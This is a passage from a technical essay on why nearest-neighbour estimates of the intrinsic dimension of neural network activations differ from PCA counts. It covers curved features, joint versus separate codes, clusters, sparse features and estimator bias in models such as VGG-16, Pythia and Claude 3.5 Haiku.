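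The nearest-neighbour estimate also depends on the number of inputs. With 10,000 random inputs and four variables, the nearest neighbour is typically 0.06 away, as a fraction of each variable's range. That is within a tuning width of 0.1, so TwoNN should return a number close to 4. With eight variables, the nearest neighbour is about 0.25 away, where the distances between activations have begun to level off, so TwoNN would return roughly 20 instead of 8, even with enough units for the code. Bringing the nearest neighbour within 0.1 would take tens of millions of inputs.

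### Joint tuning and separate subspaces

Exponential growth requires units that respond to all the variables jointly. In a network that represents the day of the week and the hour, for example, such a unit might respond to Tuesday afternoon and little else. Tuesday morning and Tuesday afternoon would then have quite different activations, despite sharing a day. The similarity between two inputs' activations is the product of their similarities in day and hour, so it is high only when both match.

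The network could also represent the day in one set of directions and the hour in another set at right angles to it. The similarities for day and hour then add, and the full list of eigenvalues is the two lists combined. With σ = 0.1, four variables need about 18 components in separate subspaces and about 710 in a joint code, though the intrinsic dimension is 4 in both cases. Adding variables in separate subspaces raises the linear and intrinsic dimensions together, so their ratio stays at about 4 however many variables there are.

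*"What" x "When" working memory representations using Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2024) leaves open the empirical question of how general joint codes are in the brain. Artificial networks allow a fairly direct test. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences produced by five independent hidden processes. Each token combined one output from each process, but the data did not mark which part came from which process. To predict the next token well, a network must track the likely state of every process.

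The state of each of the five processes takes two free numbers to describe, so separate subspaces need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint code represents each process with three numbers and takes every product of one number from each process, giving 3⁵ = 243 products, of which 242 can vary freely. Shai and colleagues calculated that the joint code would need 135 principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and the separate code 10. Both codes describe the same ten free numbers, so the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension would be a factor of about 13 for the joint code and about 1 for the separate code.

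The networks learned the separate code. Explaining 95% of the variance took about 100 components before training and 11 after. These networks were 120 units wide, too narrow to fit the full joint code, but Shai and colleagues found similar results in networks 480 units wide.

The outcome changed when some tokens were replaced with random ones, which made the processes harder to disentangle. The best estimate for one process then depended on the estimates for the others, so representing each process in a separate subspace lost information that would help prediction. The networks' activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, but under heavy noise they later spread into more. Gradient descent seems to favour separate subspaces and to add joint directions when these improve prediction enough. Since many variables in natural language depend on one another,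 a large language model could well contain both separate subspaces and joint directions, though experiments on five synthetic processes cannot show how much of each.

### Curved features in language models

Researchers have also looked for curved shapes inside trained language models. They usually study the directions that represent a single concept, so their results concern individual features and not the whole set of activations.

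The best-known examples are circles in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and grouped directions that pointed in similar ways. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in calendar order around a circle. By changing activations along these circles, they showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

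*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the Mistral days and months along a third principal component and shows that the circles bend in that direction too. The paper reports similar winding curves for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for colours and dates in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. The years fell along their curve in almost perfect chronological order.

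Modell and colleagues reduced the colours and dates from 3,072 coordinates to three components. They report clear structure in the components they left out and doubt that these are mostly noise. Three is therefore a choice made for plotting, and the full curves may occupy more than three directions.

They also explain that bending a curve into extra directions might help a network by letting the next layer compute more functions of the same variable. Each layer receives the previous layer's output largely through linear maps. If a network represents a quantity z along a simple arc, a linear map can recover z itself but not an arbitrary function of z. To make every polynomial in z up to order p available to a linear map, their construction needs a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions.

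In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest count of the linear directions that a single curve fills. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already has. They averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 average vectors. The averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, which has one dimension, while six components held 95% of the variance, a sixfold gap. When they changed the activations within this six-dimensional subspace, the model changed where it broke the line.

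They explain the six dimensions as a trade-off between precision and space. If the counts lay far enough apart on a straight line to be distinguished, the vector for 150 would have to be enormously longer than the vector for 1. A curve can keep the vectors at similar lengths and still separate neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own direction would separate them best, but would take 150 dimensions. The rippled curve is a compromise between the straight line and separate directions. For the number of characters left on the line of text, which covers a smaller range, two components held 92% of the variance.

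The curve also resembles the tuned populations that De and Chaudhuri analysed. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Putting six components into De and Chaudhuri's formula gives a tuning width of about 7% of the full range of counts, or 11 characters. That is close to half the width of each feature's range, but the match is rough because the features' ranges widen at higher counts and character count is not a circular variable.

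The evidence that the weekday circle is a continuous curve is weaker. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations along the circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect near the output. The effect changed little close to each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. They also studied activations from about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. After they removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters with few points between them.

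If the days are seven separate points, they span at most six directions and have an intrinsic dimension of 0. The circle's gap of 2 then comes from the curve that researchers drew through the points. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. They also caution that low sensitivity to small changes may not always reliably indicate a separate state.

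Their experiments also provide evidence on whether the day and the time are encoded jointly or separately. Engels and colleagues had found that expressions such as "early morning" shift a day towards its neighbour, which suggested that one circle might encode both. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but clock times moved the day by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between the average vectors for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

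In late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues likewise found the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In both cases the two variables appear to be encoded separately, but these are only two pairs, and researchers chose them because they were easy to name and measure.

### Reaching a hundredfold gap

For the measured features, the linear dimension is 2 to 6 times the intrinsic dimension. A cloud made of many such features, all varying at once in separate subspaces, should have a similar ratio. For VGG-16, TwoNN gave 18 dimensions and PCA needed about 200 components, so 18 separate curves would each have to fill about 11 directions. That is nearly twice as many as the character-count curve fills, which is close enough to make curvature a plausible explanation for VGG-16.

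Pythia's results are harder to explain this way. Its PC count is on the order of 1,000 and its TwoNN estimate on the order of 10, so each of ten separate curves would have to fill about 100 directions, as the curve with m = 50 does. But TwoNN would then give an estimate far above 10. On one such curve, only about 2% of random points are close enough to a given point for their distance to reflect their position on the curve. Among the 10,000 sentences that Lee and colleagues used, a sentence's nearest neighbour would typically be that close on only about three of the ten curves, and the other curves would add nearly the same amount to every distance. Very wiggly separate curves could therefore make the linear dimension 100 times the true dimension, but they would not produce the gap between PC count and TwoNN estimate that Lee and colleagues measured.

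A joint code can produce a large gap between the two estimates with much gentler curves. Take ten circular variables. Each has two directions, for a total of 20. Multiplying the coordinates of two variables adds four directions for each of the 45 pairs, or 180, and multiplying those of three adds eight for each of the 120 triples, or 960. Suppose the single variables hold 72% of the variance, the pairs 23% and the triples 4.5%, which is roughly what De and Chaudhuri's formula gives for very broad tuning (σ = 0.29). The PC count at 99% of the variance is then about 1,080. With 10,000 inputs, a rough calculation puts the TwoNN estimate at 11 or 12, so the PC count is about 90 times as large.

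Pythia would have to use hundreds of directions for combinations of three variables. Shai and colleagues found that small transformers do not do this when the variables are independent, so the explanation depends on how strongly the variables behind real text are linked. The same cloud would also have a participation ratio of about 39, well above the TwoNN estimate, whereas Lee and colleagues found a participation ratio below the TwoNN estimate for intact sentences. To fit that result, the explanation needs something else to concentrate Pythia's variance in a few directions.

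A large gap is also possible without extreme curves or products of variables. Engels and colleagues hypothesise that an activation vector is a sum of many low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only a few active for any one input. If so, PCA would count the directions of every feature that appears in the sample, while a nearest-neighbour estimate would mostly reflect the few active around each point. The gap could then be very large even if every feature were flat.

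## Clusters and flat pieces that point in different directions

A cloud without curvature can have a large dimension gap if it consists of flat pieces that point in different directions. A point's nearest neighbours come mostly from its own piece, so a nearest-neighbour estimate gives the dimension of one piece. PCA uses the whole cloud and counts the directions of all the pieces together.

Suppose a sample has 100 classes of inputs with 100 points each. Within each class the points form a ten-dimensional Gaussian patch, with a variance of 1 in each direction, and no two classes share a direction. Together the patches span 1,000 directions, and their centres can add up to 99 more. A rough calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of 8 or 9, slightly below the true value of 10 because 100 points are sparse in ten dimensions. The linear and TwoNN estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 100,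 as they do in Pythia, even though both are nearly correct for what they measure.

The exact gap between the linear and nearest-neighbour estimates depends on how far apart the centres are. The figures below come from simple calculations that assume no sampling error and place the centres in mutually perpendicular directions, all at the same distance from the origin.

| Share of variance due to the centres | PC count at 90% | PC count at 99% | Participation ratio |
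|---|---|---|---|
| None (all patches cross at one point) | 900 | 990 | 1,000 |
| About 50% | 900 | 1,080 | 363 |
| About 91% | 99 | 990 | 120 |

In the last row, the clusters are small compared with the distances between them, so the 99 directions that separate their centres account for nearly all the variance. The PC count at 90% is therefore the number of clusters minus one. The TwoNN estimate hardly changes from row to row.

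If all 100 patches were parallel, however, they would share the same ten directions, and the whole cloud would span at most 109 dimensions. Evidence that activations form clusters therefore only partly supports this explanation unless it also shows that the clusters vary in different directions.

### Image classes and pooled estimates

The idea that data lie on several separate pieces predates its use for language models. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis that images lie on several disconnected manifolds that may have different intrinsic dimensions. They studied the images themselves, not a network's activations.

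Brown and colleagues tested for disconnected pieces using networks that turn random noise into images. These networks are continuous functions, so they cannot turn one connected set into several separate ones. If the classes are disconnected, training a separate generator on each class should therefore work better than training one generator on everything. On handwritten digits, with the same total computation, separate generators lowered the FID score, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, from 19.1 to 13.5. Splitting the images at random instead of by class gave a score of 23.7, so the improvement did not come from having more generators. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did worse, and Brown and colleagues suspect that its 500 images per class were too few. The test is indirect, since a single generator might also struggle with classes joined by thin bridges. Brown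 and colleagues accept that some classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, may be connected.

They then ran the MLE on each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in five of the six datasets, but far less between random subsamples of the same class.

Pooling such classes can give a misleading estimate. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers and estimated their dimension as 22. They then generated another 64,000 with all but one of the generator's 120 inputs set to zero, and the estimate for these was 3. For the two sets together, the estimate was 5.

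The formula for nearest-neighbour estimates explains this result. It takes one over an average of logarithms, so pooling averages the reciprocals of the dimensions. If a share p₁ of the points lies on a piece of dimension d₁, a share p₂ on a piece of dimension d₂, and so on, and neighbours always come from the same piece, then

pooled estimate = 1 / (p₁/d₁ + p₂/d₂ + …)

If half the points have dimension 22 and half have dimension 3, the pooled estimate is 5.3. A small group of low-dimensional points can dominate the result. If 90% of a sample has dimension 50 and the other 10% lies along a curve, which has dimension 1, the pooled estimate is about 8.5. A low estimate for a mixed dataset may therefore be far below the dimension of most of its points.

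The pooled estimate does not match the usual mathematical definitions either. Schulte and Rügamer explain that the pointwise dimension can differ from piece to piece, while the Hausdorff dimension of the whole set equals that of its highest-dimensional piece. They also found that estimates made separately for each class still rise across the layers of a ResNet-34, so pooling classes does not explain that rise.

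### Regions in language models

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an early report of clusters in language models, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds in the activation spaces of models such as BERT. Earlier work had found that the activation vectors in these spaces point in similar directions and so fall within a narrow cone.

Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, measured how much the dimension varies across the activation space. They took 60,000 token vectors from the last layer of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and ran TwoNN separately on the 128 nearest neighbours of each. The estimates varied widely between tokens, which they interpret as evidence of several regions with different local geometry. Some of this variation is random error, which is roughly 9% for an estimate from 128 points. Further training on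 a set of dialogues clearly lowered the estimates for those dialogues but barely changed them for Wikipedia or Reddit text, so regions of the same space can also change separately.

A model built entirely from flat pieces describes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fairly well. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussian regions to 100 million activations at a time. Each region has a centre and its own ten-dimensional flat subspace, with some independent noise in every unit. The researchers chose ten dimensions partly to keep the computation manageable, so the number does not measure intrinsic dimension.

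Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, such as "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. The local directions separated fantasy, television comedy and spy stories in the film region, and historic registers, sports leagues and committees in the "National" region. This suggests that the regions vary in different directions, as the explanation requires.

The model's behaviour depends on both the centres and the variation around them. In Gemma, Shafran and colleagues could locate and change information about an entity's continent, country or language about as well with the centres alone as with the full mixture. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when they used only the centres.

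Still, a good fit with flat pieces does not rule out curvature, because enough small flat pieces can approximate any smooth surface. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and several neighbouring regions together covered emotions. Neighbouring regions like these could be separate clusters or pieces of one curved surface, and PCA within clusters could help to tell which.

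### From one word to many

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows most directly how clusters affect a nearest-neighbour estimate. Osman et al. varied the number of distinct final words in a dataset while keeping the number of inputs fixed.

They took passages of four consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off at a noun in the fourth sentence. Each data point was the activation vector of that noun, which also reflects the preceding text. They made eleven datasets of 10,000 points each. In one, all the passages ended in the same noun, and in another, each ended in a different noun. The other nine fell between these extremes, and each had the same number of passages for every noun. In every dataset, the text before the noun differed from passage to passage.

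Osman and colleagues used eight models, mainly Qwen3-8B, along with Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and four sizes of Pythia. They estimated dimension with GRIDE, using the neighbours ranked k/2 and k for k from 16 to 512.

Their main result follows from counting. If n different nouns share N points equally, each noun has m = N/n points. A point then has only m − 1 possible neighbours that end in the same noun. As k grows, GRIDE passes through three ranges:

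- When k is less than m, both neighbours can come from the same noun. If vectors for the same noun cluster together, the estimate describes how that noun's representation varies with context.
- When k is at least m but less than 2m, the farther neighbour must come from another noun, while the nearer one need not.
- When k is 2m or more, both neighbours must come from other nouns, so the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged.

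The switch should therefore begin at k = m, which is when the dataset has N/k distinct nouns. For 10,000 points, this is 625 nouns at k = 16 and about 20 at k = 512. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six values of k nearly coincided and rose where k/m reached 1. The switch appeared at the predicted point in all eight models. It also appeared when they replaced GRIDE with the MLE, and when they used several parts of speech instead of nouns alone.

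The estimates were lower within nouns than between them. Below the switch, datasets with fewer nouns had higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that more examples of a noun reveal more of the ways context changes it. The estimator also tends to return low values when points are scarce, which could produce the same pattern. Above the switch, more nouns raised the estimate, but the increase levelled off.

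Osman and colleagues also checked whether vectors for the same noun cluster. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same noun. In the last layers, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied datasets, still about a thousand times the share expected by chance. For datasets near the switch, the estimate had a second peak in these late layers. They attribute this peak to the change from within-noun to between-noun neighbours. Without the counting argument, it could be mistaken for a stage in the model's processing.

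Their comparison of nouns and prepositions shows that the composition of a dataset can reverse the result. At k = 128, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension than prepositions across nearly all layers of Qwen3-8B. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, with about 4 points per word on average, while the preposition sample contained only about 43, with about 230 points per word. The noun estimate therefore mostly described differences between words, and the preposition estimate mostly described variation within a word. When both samples had 25 words with 400 points each, prepositions had the higher estimate.

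TwoNN corresponds to k = 2, which is smaller than any value Osman and colleagues tested. If their rule still holds there, TwoNN would measure variation among activations with the same final word whenever each final word appears at least three times. A sample of 10,000 could meet that condition with up to about 3,300 different final words. A low TwoNN estimate could then reveal little about how the different words are arranged relative to each other, although that arrangement strongly affects PCA.

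### Sparse features and unshared pieces

Flat pieces also arise when a network represents each input with a few features from a large set. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) sets out two assumptions behind this picture, that activations are sums of feature directions and that there are more features than units. The second assumption, called superposition, means that the directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows each feature to occupy several dimensions, as Engels and colleagues do.

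If there are 1,000 feature directions and 20 are active for each input, every activation vector lies on a 20-dimensional flat piece. TwoNN can return 20 while PCA finds 1,000 directions only if near neighbours have the same active features. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 features from 1,000, so if the choice is random, no two inputs in any realistic sample will share all 20. Two inputs share 0.4 features on average. Even among 10,000 inputs, the one with the most features in common with a given input typically shares only four.

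Suppose the 1,000 directions are perpendicular and the strengths of the active features are drawn from a standard Gaussian, much as in the synthetic activations of *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). By a rough calculation, TwoNN then gives an estimate of about 50 with 10,000 inputs. A point's nearest neighbour is usually an input whose active features happen to be weak, so its vector is short, and it may share only one feature with the point. If every active feature had the same strength, the first and second neighbours would often be equally far away, and the estimate would rise to about 130.

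The intrinsic dimension is 20 in both cases, because in a large enough sample the closest neighbours would share the same 20 features. In a sample of 10,000, neighbours are too far apart for TwoNN to resolve these flat pieces. The gap in the first case is about 18 with the PC count at 90%, so sparse features produce a sizeable gap without curvature, but the TwoNN estimate does not equal the number of active features.

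Sparsity accounts for only part of the difference between 1,000 and 50. A Gaussian surrogate for this cloud fills all 1,000 dimensions, yet a similar calculation gives it a TwoNN estimate of just under 200. Most of the difference would therefore remain without any flat pieces, because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions.

If features instead occurred in only 100 fixed groups of 20, a sample of 10,000 points would have about 100 points from each group, and nearest neighbours would mostly share a group. The nearest-neighbour estimate would then be close to 20, though probably below it. Real text should lie between random combinations and fixed groups, since features related to the same subject tend to appear together.

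### Applying the explanation to VGG-16 and Pythia

Differences between image categories are unlikely to explain the gap in VGG-16, because Ansuini and colleagues seem to have compared PCA with TwoNN inside single categories. Clusters could explain it only if they exist within a category. About a dozen clusters of 18 dimensions each could supply the 200 directions that PCA found, but 500 photographs would give each cluster only about 40 points. With so few points, TwoNN would tend to return less than 18, so the clusters would need to have more dimensions than the estimate suggests.

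Flat pieces are a more natural explanation for Pythia, whose clouds contained 10,000 sequences. If the last token of each artificial sentence came from one of the grammar's 50-word slots, each final word would appear about 200 times. TwoNN would then mainly measure how one word's vector varies with context, while PCA would combine the directions of that variation for all the words and also include the differences between the words.

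When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in sentences, the TwoNN estimate fell and the PC count rose. A change in the mix of final words could explain part of the drop in the TwoNN estimate. Shuffling can put words from any slot last, so the sample has more distinct final words and fewer examples of many of them. Osman and colleagues found that having more distinct words lowers the estimate as long as neighbours end in the same word. The change in final words is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the response to shuffling developed only during training, even though the sentences stayed the same.

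The participation ratio is harder to explain with flat patches. It is at least 120 in every version of the worked example, far above Pythia's value for intact sentences, and the joint code has the same problem.

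## Why nearest-neighbour estimates come out too low

TwoNN would give a dimension of only about 200 for 10,000 points from a Gaussian cloud that spreads evenly over 1,000 dimensions, even though the cloud has no curvature, clusters or flat pieces. Some of the gap in real networks may therefore come from the estimator rather than the shape of the activations.

### Neighbours that are too far away

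Nearest-neighbour estimators assume that the density of points is constant out to the farthest neighbour they use. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is too far away for this to hold. In a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, a typical point lies 10 units from the centre, and two random points lie about 14 units apart. By a rough calculation, a typical point's nearest neighbour among 10,000 points is still about 10.5 units away, so a ball that reaches it has about the same radius as the cloud.

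In 100 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the line from a point to the centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, a move of 10.5 units in such a direction, starting 10 units from the centre, ends about 14.5 units from the centre, where the density is about 10²⁴ times lower. A ball growing around the starting point therefore takes in mostly empty space, and the number of points inside it grows more slowly than r¹⁰⁰, where r is its radius. At the distance of the nearest neighbour, the number grows roughly as r⁵⁶. TwoNN estimates the dimension from this growth rate, so it returns about 56.

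Nearest-neighbour estimates also come out too low for a cloud of points with hard edges, even if its density is constant inside. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball or cube lies close to its surface, so the neighbourhood of a typical point extends past the edge into empty space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes TwoNN's low estimates to such boundary effects.

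### A formula for Gaussian clouds

For a Gaussian cloud, one can estimate the bias from the variance spectrum and the number of points N. The calculation below is approximate because it treats every point as typical, meaning that the point's squared coordinate along each principal component equals that component's eigenvalue λ.

Let R be the distance from such a point to another random point. Choose a positive number t, and write u = 2tλ for each eigenvalue. The average of e^(−tR²) is then the product, over all the eigenvalues, of

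(1 + u)^(−1/2) · e^(−½·u/(1 + u))

The saddle-point method approximates the chance that R² is less than some value s. It multiplies this average by e^(ts) and uses the t that makes the result smallest, which is the t for which

s = Σ [λ/(1 + u) + λ/(1 + u)²]

The nearest of N points lies at about the distance where this chance equals 1/N. Taking logarithms gives an equation for t:

Σ [½·ln(1 + u) − ½·u/(1 + u)²] = ln N

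The apparent dimension is the rate at which the logarithm of the chance rises with the logarithm of the distance. That rate is 2ts, or

apparent dimension = Σ [u/(1 + u) + u/(1 + u)²]

Each term in the last sum lies between 0 and 1, so each direction counts as a fraction of a dimension. As N grows, t and u grow too, so every term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the true dimension. The table gives rough results for clouds with equal eigenvalues. Its last column shows how many points the estimate would need to reach 90% of the true value.

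| True dimension | Estimate from 500 points | Estimate from 10,000 points | Points needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 9.8 | about 110 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 18 | about 11,500 |
| 50 | 31 | 35 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 48 | 56 | about 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 172 | 207 | about 10²⁰³ |

Each extra dimension multiplies the number of points needed by about 1.6, so more data helps very little once the true dimension is well above 20. When the true dimension D is very high, the estimate approaches 2.3·√(D·ln N), where N is the number of points, so it grows only as the square root of D.

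Using more distant neighbours makes the bias worse, because the density changes more over a larger ball. In the formula, moving from the nearest neighbour to the k-th replaces N with N/k. For the 100-dimensional cloud with 10,000 points, the estimate falls from 56 at the nearest neighbour to about 42 at the hundredth. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) reports that larger k also tends to give smaller estimates in practice, both for the MLE and for an extension of TwoNN to k neighbours.

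### Published simulations

Simulations with known dimensions support this explanation. In Binnie and colleagues' tests on a ten-dimensional sphere, the TwoNN estimate rises from 9.2 with 625 points to 9.5 with 5,000. The formula gives 9.5 and 9.7 for a Gaussian cloud, so it slightly understates the bias on the sphere. They also found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of moderately high-dimensional flat data, and that the bias grows with dimension for points in a cube. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) also reports that TwoNN needs very many points for higher-dimensional cubes.

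Schulte and Rügamer extended the comparison to higher dimensions because most earlier demonstrations had stopped at fairly low ones, where the bias looks small. They placed 5,000 points uniformly in balls of different dimensions, generated 20 datasets for each dimension, and ran TwoNN and the MLE with 20 neighbours. Both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension rose, and changing the number of neighbours did not remove the bias. In a separate test with the true dimension fixed at 50, changing the ambient dimension had little effect. For 5,000 points, the formula gives estimates of about 35, 54 and 199 for Gaussian clouds with 50, 100 and 1,000 dimensions.

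Ansuini and colleagues describe TwoNN as accurate below about 20 dimensions and moderately too low above that, and they advise treating their estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. "Moderately" seems too mild for their highest estimates, the peaks of 100 to 120 in the VGG and ResNet networks from 500 images. According to the formula, a flat cloud with equal variances would need about 370 to 510 dimensions to give estimates that high.

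A lower bound is useful for some arguments but not for others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* uses TwoNN to argue that the "perceptual manifolds" of machines (roughly, all the inputs that a network recognises as a given concept) have a far higher dimension than natural images of that concept. Underestimating the machine's dimension makes that conclusion safer. But the dimension gap is a ratio with the nearest-neighbour estimate in its denominator, so an underestimate makes the gap look larger than it is.

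TwoNN can also overestimate the dimension. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested it on 500 noisy points from spheres of one to eight dimensions in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were too high by factors of roughly 2 to 18, with an estimate of 18.7 for a circle, the one-dimensional sphere. The paper attributes this to small samples, curvature and the high ambient dimension, but noise alone could explain much of it. If the circle has radius 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, the noise moves two points about 0.4 apart, while neighbours on the circle are only about 0.006 apart. TwoNN would then mostly measure the dimension of the noise. An estimate is therefore a lower bound only if noise and fine wiggles do not dominate the distances between neighbours.

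### Why the true dimension cannot rise between layers

Schulte and Rügamer use a theorem about how functions change dimension to argue that the underestimates do not preserve the order of the layers, so a layer with a higher estimate may not have a higher dimension. If so, the estimates are unreliable even for comparing layers.

A function is *Lipschitz* if, for some constant L, its outputs for any two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs. Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual connections and normalisation. Standard self-attention, which lets each token draw on the others, is Lipschitz only when the inputs are bounded. Operations whose outputs can jump, such as rounding or keeping only the largest few values, are not Lipschitz. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz,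 so the theorem covers most trained networks on bounded inputs.

The proof compares small balls before and after a layer. Suppose the layer maps a point x to y. Every input within distance ρ of x then lands within distance Lρ of y, so the ball around y contains at least as large a share of the distribution as the ball around x did. Write m(ρ) for the share around x and n(Lρ) for the share around y:

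n(Lρ) ≥ m(ρ)

Take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ). This is negative for small ρ, so the inequality reverses:

log n(Lρ) / log(Lρ) ≤ log m(ρ) / (log L + log ρ)

As ρ goes to zero, log L becomes negligible beside log ρ. The left side then approaches the pointwise dimension at y, and the right side approaches the pointwise dimension at x. The dimension after the layer therefore cannot exceed the dimension before it, however large L is. The same holds for the Hausdorff dimension and for data on several separate manifolds.

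Nearest-neighbour estimates usually rise in the early layers, although the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. Ansuini and colleagues saw this rise in image classifiers. Schulte and Rügamer found it in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and GRIDE at six scales. A higher estimate therefore does not always mean a higher dimension. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension.

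That conclusion is right for comparisons between layers, but the estimates could still be valid lower bounds. If so, the theorem implies that the inputs have at least as many dimensions as the highest estimate in any layer. In Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, TwoNN gave about 30 for raw ImageNet photographs from seven categories. Ansuini and colleagues used the same seven categories and found peaks of at least 100 inside VGG and ResNet networks. If those peaks are lower bounds, the photographs must have at least 100 dimensions, and TwoNN underestimates their dimension by a factor of more than three. The estimates would then rise in the early layers because the bias shrinks.

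When Ansuini and colleagues varied the brightness of the digits, the TwoNN estimate fell, although an extra source of variation cannot lower the true dimension. A network that removes the brightness variation can therefore raise the estimate without adding any dimensions.

### Text has dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer make a simpler argument. A model has a finite vocabulary, so one can list all possible prompts, and each prompt gives one fixed activation vector per token in each layer. The possible activation vectors therefore form a countable set of points. If one of these points has positive probability c, every ball around it has probability at least c, however small its radius r. As r shrinks to zero, the logarithm of the ball's probability stays bounded while log r goes to minus infinity, so the pointwise dimension, which is the limit of their ratio, is zero in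 every layer.

Schulte and Rügamer do not apply this argument to images. Stored images are also finite in number, but they regard the pixels as rounded measurements of continuous light, whereas there is no meaningful path between two words. The difference therefore depends on which idealisation suits the data, not on what the computer stores.

The limiting dimension is indeed zero, but no sample could be large enough to show it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁸⁰ sequences of 17 tokens, and nearest-neighbour estimates typically use about 10,000 of them. The limiting dimension also cannot be used to compare the layers of a language model, because it is zero in all of them. A useful dimension for text must therefore describe the cloud at a finite distance.

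### What the estimates follow

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the rise in the estimates. In the language models, the distances to the first, second, 32nd and 64th neighbours all grew from layer to layer. In the early layers they grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. For example, if the first two neighbours are 10 and 11 units away, the ratio is 1.1, and TwoNN gives a dimension of about 7 for a cloud with that median ratio. Adding 20 units to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.033 and raises the estimate to about 21. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

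They ruled out layer width as the cause, because these language models have the same width in every layer. The average angle between activation vectors also changed little with depth. But the length of the vectors grew in much the same way as the distances between neighbours. This growth can change the estimates only if the cloud of vectors stretches unevenly, because stretching it equally in all directions leaves every distance ratio unchanged.

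To measure this, Schulte and Rügamer calculated the entropy of the variance spectrum. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get its share p of the variance. The entropy is

S = −Σ p·ln p

The entropy is zero if one direction holds all the variance, and ln D if D directions hold equal amounts. In the three language models, it rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. They found a similar match in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and therefore suggest that nearest-neighbour estimates mainly reflect how variance is spread over linear directions. Entropy can rise between layers without contradicting the theorem, because a layer can spread variance more evenly over existing directions.

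The saddle-point formula gives a reason to expect this match. In a Gaussian cloud of a given size, the apparent dimension depends only on the spectrum, and it is higher when the variance is spread more evenly across directions. But in real networks, nearest-neighbour distances must also depend on structure that the covariance matrix leaves out, since shuffling words moved the PC count and the TwoNN estimate in opposite directions in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

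### Is a dimension at finite scale useful?

A defender of nearest-neighbour estimates can accept the theorem and reply that the limiting value is not the quantity of interest. A sheet of paper has a thickness and looks like a tangle of fibres under a microscope, but calling it two-dimensional is still useful at the scale of a hand. A network also cannot use differences too small to affect its later layers.

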